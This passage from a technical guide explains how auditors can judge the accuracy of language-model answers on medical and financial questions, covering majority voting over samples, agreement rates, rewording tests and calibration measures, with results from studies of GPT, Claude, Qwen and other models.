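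(2m + 1 choose m + 1) × [q(1 − q)]ᵐ⁺¹ × (2q − 1)

Two more samples can change the result only when one side is ahead by a single vote. The last factor, 2q − 1, determines the direction of the change. It is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below it, so adding samples favours the answer that the model already prefers. If ties are broken at random, an even number of samples is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it, so 16 samples are no better than 15.

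As votes are added, accuracy on a whole test approaches the share of questions on which q is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. In the test of 100 questions, a single sample is right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the time. Voting corrects the occasional errors on the 80 questions that the model usually gets right, but it also discards the occasional correct answers on the other 20, so accuracy cannot exceed 80% however many votes are taken.

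Agreement doesn't help find those 20 questions either. When a question has only two possible answers, the distribution of agreement is exactly the same whether the model is right 95% of the time or wrong 95% of the time. Fifteen samples are unanimous on about 46% of the questions in each group, so an auditor who accepts only unanimous answers discards more than half the questions and still has an error rate of 20%.

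More votes can reduce average accuracy after first raising it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples, with diminishing returns after about 40. Liu gives a counterexample. Suppose each sample has a 90% chance of being correct on 70% of questions and a 40% chance on the rest. Accuracy is 75% with one sample and peaks at 78.9% with five. It then falls to 76.4% with 15 and approaches 70%, because additional votes soon add little on the easy questions but keep reducing accuracy on the hard ones.

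A small trial may not reveal how accurate majority voting becomes with many samples. Liu proves that accuracy at any finite set of sample sizes cannot, in general, determine the limit it approaches as the number of samples grows. With five samples, a question the model answers correctly with probability q = 0.51 is almost indistinguishable from one with q = 0.49, but with enough samples the vote is almost always right on the first and wrong on the second.

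With three or more possible answers, the spread of errors among the wrong ones also matters. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) derives a condition under which agreement guarantees that the model's most likely answer is right. If the most likely wrong answer accounts for at most 1/L of the total probability of error, agreement above 1/L is enough, provided there are enough samples to measure agreement accurately. For example, L is 2 when errors are split evenly between two wrong answers, so agreement above 50% is enough. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, L is 1 and no level of agreement is enough. On questions where a model's most likely answer was wrong, the median estimate of L was only 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the model. Nobody can calculate L for a new question without already knowing the right answer.

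### Why more samples add no evidence about the world

Let p stand for the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. Samples are random draws from p, so once p is known, they carry no further information about which answer is right:

P(answer is right | p, samples) = P(answer is right | p)

An auditor doesn't know p but can estimate it from samples. If the model gives an answer 80% of the time, an estimate from ten samples is typically off by about 13 percentage points, one from 50 by about 6, and one from 1,000 by about 1. Taking more samples gives a more exact measurement of the model's preference, but it doesn't show whether an 80% preference means that the answer is probably right. It is like asking one doctor the same question 100 times, rather than asking 100 doctors. The auditor can learn whether the preference predicts accuracy only by looking at other questions with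 known answers. A sample may contain an argument or a reference that the reader can check, but then the evidence comes from the check rather than from the model's repeating the answer.

### A large audit of GPT-4.1

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest of these tests. It uses 265,000 samples that 53 students collected for a graduate course. The students had to draw 50 samples per question at temperature 1.0. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which gives four options for each, and from AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the GPT-4.1 samples.

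For each of twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. The correlation is 0 if answers with higher agreement are no more likely to be right, and positive if they are more likely to be right. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and all remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the correlation can be below 1 even for a perfect signal. The maximum is about 0.87 if half the answers are right and no two questions tie on agreement. Even allowing for this limit, most of the correlations are weak, especially on GPQA.

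The table gives the GPQA results for a threshold of 80% agreement. The last column follows from the other three.

| Model | Error rate, all answers | Share with agreement of at least 80% | Error rate among these | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
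| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the highest agreement across samples, but its agreement was the least useful for predicting accuracy. Keeping only answers with at least 80% agreement reduced its error rate only from 52% to 48%, compared with a reduction from 42% to 28% for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong with high agreement for every student who tested it.

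The students' data support only limited conclusions because the students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record the exact version of the model or when they ran it. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with a fixed prompt, recorded the model versions, and took 20 samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (89% against 82% on average), while both models answered 48% of the questions correctly. This test was too small to establish that agreement was a worse guide to accuracy for GPT-4.1.

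Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer, which would inflate the number of apparent high-agreement errors. Both tests are very hard for these models, so the 48% figure is not an estimate of how often a model is wrong on ordinary medical or financial questions.

Ding also ran three Claude models, all since superseded, with ten samples on each of the same 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 43%. As in the GPT-4.1 result, the largest model had the highest agreement but not the highest accuracy, though the accuracy gap was only two questions (Opus was right on 58% and Sonnet on 63%). Ding could not control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning, and presents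 the check as exploratory.

### The effect of answer position

In a multiple-choice test, a model may agree with itself partly because it prefers a letter or a position. To test this, Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each. A model unaffected by position would choose the same answer in every order, but GPT-4.1 mini did so on only 35% of the questions and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both chose option D about 15% of the time, although it was correct in a quarter of the original questions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, though the confidence intervals overlap.

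Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found no such effect on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly in their original order and 98.7% after shuffling, and only five questions changed between right and wrong. The models in Ku's study reasoned before answering, and the questions were much easier for them. Either difference could explain the contrast with Ding's result.

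The simplest precaution is to shuffle the options for each sample and compare the content of the answers instead of the letters. A similar problem could arise in free-text advice when a client asks whether to choose fund A or fund B, so an auditor can swap the two names in half the samples.

### Small models on hard questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64 samples, separately for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The samples came from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, both since superseded.

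Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. For example, voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on a question where 10% of samples are right, but can raise it by up to 60 points where the right answer is the most common, at 40%.

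These percentages mostly reflect how hard the test was. Qwen's vote over 64 samples was wrong on about 63% of the questions. On most of these, Qwen had occasionally given the right answer, so voting made it less accurate on those questions. If the vote had been right 90% of the time, voting could have lowered accuracy on only about a tenth of the questions. Llama also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Still, the study shows that average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on most questions, which matters if those questions are all about the same condition or type of client.

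Agreement was also a poor guide to which majority answers were right:

| Agreement | Qwen, majority right | Llama, majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Qwen, only the highest agreement band was clearly more accurate than the others, and almost half of its answers were still wrong. For Llama, the highest band was the least accurate, though it contained only 35 questions. Bahuguna tested a method that takes eight samples first, accepts the most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64 samples. It was no more accurate than always voting over 64. None of the 22 settings tested gave a meaningful improvement.

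### Medical and financial questions

Wang, Wang and Yang measured the same thing on medical exam questions, with eight samples per question from Qwen3-8B, a small model since superseded. The error rate among unanimous answers varied greatly from test to test:

| Test | Questions with unanimous answers | Error rate among these |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
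| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

The model did little better than guessing on MedXpertQA's expert-level questions. A user who saw eight identical answers couldn't tell whether the chance of error was 13% or 79%. An error rate measured on general medical questions therefore may not hold for a specialist topic.

On the first three tests, the AUROC of agreement was between 0.64 and 0.70, slightly better than chance. Even this predictive value can disappear when samples influence one another. When the model's eight answers disagreed, the researchers' system retrieved documents, showed the model its earlier answers, and asked again until all eight matched. Final agreement was nearly always 100%, and its AUROC was about 0.51. On MedQA, the error rate was 13.4% when the answers matched at once, but 58.2% when reaching agreement took four rounds. An auditor of such a system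 should record the agreement among the first, independent samples.

Training on medical text can make a model more consistent without removing its errors. Pinhanez and colleagues found that MedLlama3, a medical version of Llama 3, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 96% of MedQA questions at temperature 0.3. A quarter of those consistent answers were wrong, and they made up about nine-tenths of the model's errors, so checking for low agreement would have caught few of its mistakes.

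Free-text answers can also be wrong in every sample. *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, which tested a model that has since been superseded, collected 30 answers to each of 30 questions about dental X-rays in orthodontics. Experts graded all 30 answers correct on seven questions and all 30 incorrect on four. They graded only correctness, so the study doesn't show whether the model repeated the same mistake on those four questions or made different ones.

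For finance, *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing, gave models two versions of the documents for each case. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to make an error on the second version after an error on the first as after a correct answer. For GPT-5.5, since superseded, the ratio was 6.8. *MortarBench* concludes that most errors came from consistent false beliefs, but the ratio alone doesn't establish that. If a model made random errors on 1% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and a tenth of the cases were hard, the ratio would be about 12, even though the model had no false belief about any case. The result does show that errors cluster on the same cases, but an auditor has to compare the wrong answers themselves to find out whether the model repeats the same error.

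### Tests on more recent models

As models improve, they make fewer errors, but they repeat many of the remaining ones across samples. Ku sampled five answers per question from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all since superseded). Each model gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 94% of the 1,037 LSAT questions, and voting raised each model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Ku describes the errors of such models as deterministic because the same wrong answer usually came up all five times.

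Voting across samples raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 of its 28 errors and introducing none. Most of its single-sample errors were therefore random. Only the ten errors that remained could be ones that more samples would not fix.

Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three further samples. Agreement predicted accuracy with an AUROC of 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5 (since superseded) and 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash, somewhat better than in the medical tests. But all three samples supported the wrong answer in two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine. With so few errors, these fractions are very uncertain.

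*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested the newest models discussed here on 1,700 questions, each presented with its options in eight different orders. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the same option in all eight orders on 80.9% of the questions, and 21.5% of those answers were wrong, so it repeated the same wrong answer on about one question in six. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave unanimous answers less often, on 63.5% to 76.5% of questions, and 19% to 21% of those answers were wrong. Each model was more accurate on its unanimous answers than overall. A preference for one position can't explain the repeated errors, because the order changed each time.

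### Where agreement is useful

Agreement is worth measuring, although it is a poor guarantee of accuracy. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all twelve of Ding's comparisons. Low agreement is a particularly useful warning. In the GPQA results above, 62% to 70% of the answers with less than 80% agreement were wrong.

Agreement can also show which questions are worth paying to sample more. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree sufficiently. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, with the same error rate. Bahuguna's rule matched the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with 29% to 37% fewer samples. Both rules save money by stopping once the vote is settled, even if the winning answer is wrong.

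Using agreement to decide which model should answer is riskier. Ding simulated a system that sent low-agreement questions to a more expensive model. The system's accuracy peaked at 36%, below the 40% that GPT-4.1 mini scored alone, because the most expensive model was no more accurate on the hard questions. For medical or financial advice, it makes more sense to send low-agreement questions to a person or an outside source.

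## Testing whether rewording the question exposes the error

When all the samples agree, the cheapest further check is to change the question, in case its wording caused the error.

Some changes should leave the answer as it was, and others should change it in a known way. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, express each test as a rule:

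R(x₁, x₂) ⇒ S(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are two versions of a question, f(x) is the model's answer to x, R is a relation between the questions, and S is the relation that should then hold between the answers. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two answers should mean the same thing. An auditor can apply this rule without a reference answer, because if the model answers yes to one paraphrase and no to the other, at least one answer is wrong.

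### Building the variants

Suppose a woman with a bacterial sinus infection asks whether she can take amoxicillin. She has no allergies and takes no other medicines, and the reference answer is yes.

| Change | New version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is amoxicillin suitable for me?" | Yes |
| Translation | The same question in Spanish | Yes |
| Reordered options | "No or yes?" instead of "Yes or no?" | Yes |
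| Irrelevant addition | She works in a library | Yes |
| Negation | "Should I avoid amoxicillin?" | No |
| Decisive new fact | She once had a severe allergic reaction to penicillin | No |

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces this division to CheckList, an earlier set of tests for language software. CheckList called them invariance tests and directional expectation tests. (Changing who is asking is a test for bias, and needs a different design.)

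An auditor needs both kinds of test because a model can pass every invariance test by ignoring the details. A model that answers yes to every question about amoxicillin, for example, will be right in the first four rows and wrong in the last two.

Models often fail on negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only by a negation, and models changed their answers just 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. But this failure may only mean that the model mishandled the word "not", so it is weak evidence about its medical or financial knowledge.

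A decisive new fact is a better test of advice. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They started from cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely and wrote each one up as a patient's own account. They then replaced only the details that pointed to the correct diagnosis with details that pointed to its closest rival. Their main measure is

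bias trap rate = pairs where the model repeats the original diagnosis / pairs where it got the original case right

where the top line counts only pairs in which the original diagnosis was correct. If a model gets 80 of 100 original cases right and repeats the same diagnosis on 32 of the 80 altered cases, the rate is 40%. Chen and colleagues report high rates even for models that did well on the original cases. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 (since superseded) ignored the decisive details altogether.

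### Checking the variants

A faulty variant of a question produces a false alarm. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all since superseded. Of the 967 apparent failures they checked by hand, only 62% were real faults. Bad variants were the most common cause of false alarms. In one, a simulated typing error changed "capital of Chile" to "apitpul of Chile".

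In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases in ways that auditors can copy. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because such a small change in wording would hardly test anything. One model then judged whether both versions asked for the same information, and another judged whether each logically implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

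Someone who knows both languages needs to check the translations. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* suggests that translation can subtly change meaning and lead to faulty reasoning.

Reworded medical questions also need a clinician's review, because a change that looks harmless may alter the right answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of triage advice, compared models' answers with physicians' verdicts before and after a rewrite. When the rewrite changed the tone, the physicians' majority verdict also changed in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, and the researchers excluded those cases. Most of the models' loss of accuracy remained after the exclusion, so the style of the text was affecting the models' answers.

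Variants that should change the answer are harder to write, especially for a model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had models alter clinical cases just enough to change the correct answer. Of the 672 invalid attempts it examined, 57% left the answer unchanged and 26% altered the case too much. For *MedEinst*, at least two of three models had to confirm that an altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians then reviewed 1,500 case pairs and found 96.1% valid.

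### Interpreting the answers

A model may answer two paraphrases of a question differently by chance. If it gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, whatever the wording, single answers to two paraphrases will differ 32% of the time. When Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test until each had ten runs, only 28% failed all ten times. An auditor should therefore draw several samples for each version of the question and compare the most common answers.

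| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers vary within a single wording | The model is uncertain, and repeated sampling would have shown it |
| Each wording has a stable answer, but the answers differ | The wording affects the answer, and at least one answer is wrong |
| Paraphrases get the same answer, and so does a version with a decisive new fact | The model ignores the fact, and at least one answer is wrong |
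| Paraphrases get the same answer, and it changes correctly with the facts | The answer is right, or the model has a false belief that these variants don't touch |

When rewording a question changes a model's answer, both answers may be wrong. On public health questions, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that one type of rewrite changed about 19.5% of answers for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 nano (both since superseded). Accuracy fell less for Qwen (six percentage points) than for GPT-4.1 nano (eight), because Qwen more often switched from one wrong answer to another.

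Many wrong answers also pass, because a model that gets the original input wrong often gets the variant wrong in the same way. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the answer to the original input was wrong about 37% of the time, and comparing the versions exposed only about a quarter of those errors. On question answering, the task most like giving advice, it exposed about one in eight.

### The Vanguard study of financial questions

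*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), a paper by researchers at the investment company Vanguard, measured how many wrong answers to finance questions persist when the questions are reworded. It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, on 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice questions from Level 1 of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, Level 2 of the same exam, and the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam. The fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables.

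They changed the questions in up to ten ways:

- paraphrasing the question
- translating it into Spanish, French or German
- reordering the options
- relabelling the options, for example from A, B, C to X, Y, Z
- rewording the wrong options
- adding true context
- adding irrelevant text
- swapping symmetric conditions
- negating the question
- repeating it with different instructions for reasoning

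For each kind of change, one model wrote three variants of the question and another checked them; 98.8% passed. Each of the 23,170 observations consists of the answers to the original question and its three variants.

The agreement score for multiple-choice questions is

1 − H / log n, with H = −Σₐ pₐ log pₐ

where n is the number of answers, here four, and pₐ is the share that give answer a. The score is 1 if all four match and 0 if all four differ. The researchers counted 0.8 or more as high agreement, which gives this four-way table:

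| Agreement score | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Low-agreement answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as high-agreement ones. Accepting only high-agreement answers lowers the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. But the accepted answers make up 90% of the total and still contain 60% of the errors (1,213 of 2,014). The filter also discards 1,577 right answers to remove 801 wrong ones.

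Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduces high-agreement errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova take this small drop as a sign that the errors are structural, but it is partly due to the limited number of possible scores. Four answers can score only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.59 or 1, so on multiple-choice questions every threshold from 0.6 upwards requires all four to match. Requiring a perfect score would still leave about 58% of the errors in the accepted set.

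The study also reports that 77.7% of the high-agreement errors were identical across all variants, and interprets this as a stable preference for one wrong answer. That percentage seems to depend mainly on the mix of question types. It amounts to 942 errors, exactly the number of high-agreement errors on the three multiple-choice sets, where a score above 0.8 already requires identical answers. The other 271 match the number on FinQA:

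| Question set | Wrong answers | With high agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

The FinQA errors may be just as stable, because free-form answers can differ in format or rounding and still mean the same.

No single kind of change exposed most of the errors. High-agreement errors made up 3.5% to 9.7% of observations for every kind of change and both models, except for negation with Claude Opus 4.5, where they made up 0.2%. For paraphrases, the rates were 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.3% for GPT-5.5. When the researchers repeated the question and changed only the instructions for reasoning, the rates were 5.0% and 4.9%. Paraphrasing therefore left at least as many errors hidden as repeating the question did, although the two tests may not cover exactly the same questions.

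The 23,170 observations come from about 800 questions, so the numbers are less precise than they would be if each observation used a different question. One question that a model always gets wrong could count more than twenty times. Each observation also covers only three variants of one kind, so the study doesn't measure how many errors would persist across all ten kinds.

The two models often failed on the same items. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 45 high-agreement errors across the 4,264 items both answered. They shared 159, or 3.54 times as many, and 282 errors in all. Some overlap is likely even without a shared misconception, because the same questions are hard for both models.

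Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend that anyone who relies on agreement instead of reference answers disclose three figures for each kind of change:

1. the error rate in the accepted set, which is the high-agreement error rate (5.8% here)
2. the share of all errors that have high agreement (60%)
3. the share of high-agreement errors that are identical across variants (77.7%)

The error rate among accepted answers matters most to users, who see only those answers. The share of identical errors can be compared only between tests that use the same answer format. All three measures require a sample of questions with reference answers.

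### A clinical test with five prompt styles

Agreement was a much worse guide in a small medical test. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five small models on 200 MedQA questions at temperature 0. It presented each question in five prompt styles: the original, a formal version, a simplified version, one that asked the model to play a physician, and one with minimal instructions.

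Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters that has since been superseded, chose the same option in all five styles on 127 of the 200 questions, and that option was wrong on 77 of them (61%). Its most common answer was wrong on 60% of all 200 questions, so its unanimous answers were no more likely to be right than its answers overall.

In one case, a woman had recurrent chest pain that came on at rest and woke her at night, a pattern that suggests spasm of the coronary arteries. The correct choice was isosorbide dinitrate, which widens blood vessels. Gemma 2 chose propranolol, a beta-blocker, every time.

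Only the instructions around each question changed, not the case description or the order of the options, so a preference for option D could also have produced the propranolol answers. Paraphrasing the cases and shuffling the options might have exposed some of the 77 errors.

### Persistent and prompt-dependent errors

A model that repeats an error across five prompts may still answer correctly on a sixth. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, test for this by using equivalent versions of a question, different instructions and different decoding settings. If the first answer is wrong but any of these conditions produces the right one, the error is prompt-dependent, which they call a "semantic illusion". If every condition produces a confident wrong answer, the error is persistent, which they call a "confabulation". They put a question in a separate category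 if the model never answers it correctly but admits uncertainty at least once.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, both since superseded, on short factual questions with ten variants each:

| Category | Without an invitation to express doubt | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-dependent | 62% | 64% |
| Persistent | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

An instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain exposed most of the errors that would otherwise have looked persistent. Adding it to an audit takes little effort and is useful, provided the auditor also checks how often it leads the model to express uncertainty about correct answers.

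The categories were fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. Testing more paraphrases can move an error from persistent to prompt-dependent but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

An error counts as prompt-dependent if just one paraphrase produces the right answer, which is a lenient criterion. In the median case, only 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so a majority vote would still usually be wrong. The test also needs a stricter threshold for multiple-choice questions, because with four options and ten variants, random guessing would produce the right answer at least once 94% of the time.

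These low percentages also help explain why so many errors persisted in the Vanguard study. Suppose each wording independently has a 15% chance of leading to the right answer. The chance that every variant gives a wrong answer would then be 61% with three variants, 20% with ten, and less than 1% with thirty. Some errors that looked stable over three variants might therefore have proved prompt-dependent over ten or more.

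How often rewording helps also depends on the kind of question. Faghih and colleagues found that at least one paraphrase produced the right answer on 45% of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 had first failed, but on only 20% of those it had first failed in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Taking a majority vote over the paraphrases lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 76.3% to 75.1%, because it corrected 13.5% of the initial failures but turned 5.8% of the far more numerous initial successes into errors.

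Asking a model to paraphrase the question before answering does not replace separate tests. Faghih and colleagues tried this with seven models on SimpleQA. Six gave more correct answers, but six also gave more wrong ones, mostly because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

Knowing which kind of error a model has made helps in choosing a remedy. Kim and colleagues found that when methods used uncertainty to detect errors, about 30% of the detected prompt-dependent errors were then corrected, compared with 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors.

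### Errors that rewording can expose

Rewording is most useful when something in the prompt causes the error, such as a misleading first impression, the order of the options or the tone of the message. Sampling several answers to each of about ten checked paraphrases should reveal many of these errors. Adding a decisive fact to the question can expose a model that gives every patient or client the typical answer.

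Neither method reliably exposes a misconception or an outdated rule that the model applies consistently. Suppose a tax-free allowance for investment gains has fallen from $6,000 to $3,000, but a model still uses the old figure. However the question is worded, the model will correctly say that a $2,000 gain is tax-free and that part of a $10,000 gain is taxable. Its answer about whether any tax is due will be wrong only for gains between $3,000 and $6,000, and an auditor has to know the current allowance to recognise the error.

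## Calibrating confidence scores and checking what they miss

Rewording a question doesn't reveal an error that a model makes under every wording. Such an error might still be detectable, for example if the model's wrong answers have lower probabilities or lower stated confidence than its right ones. Researchers have proposed many scores based on such signals. Before relying on one, an auditor has to check whether answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time, and whether wrong answers score lower than right ones.

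### The available scores

| Score | Calculation | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of samples that give the most common answer | Several samples |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the samples across different meanings | Several samples and a way to compare meanings |
| Token probability | Probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer | Token probabilities from the provider |
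| Stated confidence | Number that the model gives for how sure it is | One extra request |
| True-or-false judgement | Probability that the model calls its own answer true | One extra request, ideally with token probabilities |
| Probe | Output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal state | Access to the model's internals, and usually reference answers |

Semantic entropy comes from work that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They draw about ten samples and put two in the same group if each logically implies the other. If a share pₖ of the samples falls in group k, then

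semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose six of ten samples recommend 500 mg of a drug, three recommend 250 mg and one recommends 1,000 mg. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. If the other four samples had each given a different dose, agreement would still be 60%, but the entropy would be 1.23. The entropy is zero when all ten samples agree.

Semantic entropy detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and warn that it doesn't help when outputs are "systematically bad". They call the arbitrary errors "confabulations", almost the opposite of how Kim and colleagues use the word.

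An auditor can calculate confidence from the token probabilities of a single answer, but the result depends on how the auditor combines them. Suppose the first token of a diagnosis has a probability of 10%, and the four tokens that complete the name have 99% each. Multiplying all five gives 9.6%, while averaging them gives 81%. In a real case from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity" had an average token probability of 75%, although the model had been very uncertain about the first of its five tokens.

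The confidence a model states is the easiest score to obtain, but it can differ greatly from the model's token probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *When Confidence Fails*, using medical questions from which they had removed the correct option. Llama 3 8B, since superseded, stated an average confidence of 97%, but its token probabilities averaged 28%, barely above the 25% that an even split between four options would give. The researchers couldn't make the comparison for GPT-5 because its provider didn't supply token probabilities.

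For a true-or-false judgement, the auditor shows the model its own answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of the token "True" or, if that probability isn't available, the share of repeated judgements in which the model answers "True".

A probe uses the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes at each step. Developers usually train it on answers already known to be right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, instead trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which requires no reference answers and avoids drawing five to ten samples for every new question. These probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, though they were less accurate than sampling. They probably share sampling's main weakness, which is that it misses self-consistent errors. Such an error has an entropy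 of zero, so the probe learns to treat it as a certain answer.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if, among answers with a confidence of c, a share c are right. The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts the n answers into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and the other two terms are averages within that bin. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error over individual answers:

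Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose an auditor uses agreement as the confidence score for 100 answers:

| Agreement | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32, so confidence differs from accuracy by 32 percentage points on average. The Brier score is (30 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9² + 16 × 0.4² + 24 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.358.

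Now the auditor relabels the 90% answers as 50% and the 60% answers as 40%. The ECE drops to zero and the Brier score to 0.246. But the 30 wrong answers in the top row still have the same score as the 30 right ones, and the AUROC stays at 0.55. The relabelled scores are barely better than giving all 100 answers the same confidence, 46%, which would also produce an ECE of zero, with a Brier score of 0.248.

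The top row is not far-fetched: in Ding's audit, nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to hard science questions were wrong.

Real scores can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scores on 12 models that read images and text, using 1,680 questions about medical images. For Molmo-72B, since superseded, the probability of the chosen option's letter ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.60, but its ECE was 0.35. A score based on the spread of the sampled answers had a better ECE, 0.11, but a worse AUROC, 0.55.

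Some models are well calibrated without any correction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have not gone through post-training, are remarkably well calibrated when confidence is measured by how often their sampled answers share a meaning. Post-training makes answers more alike, so this may not hold for the models people use. Even perfect calibration doesn't separate every error from the correct answers. If a model is right on 98% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 98%, the other 2% are wrong but have the same high score.

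### Recalibration and abstention

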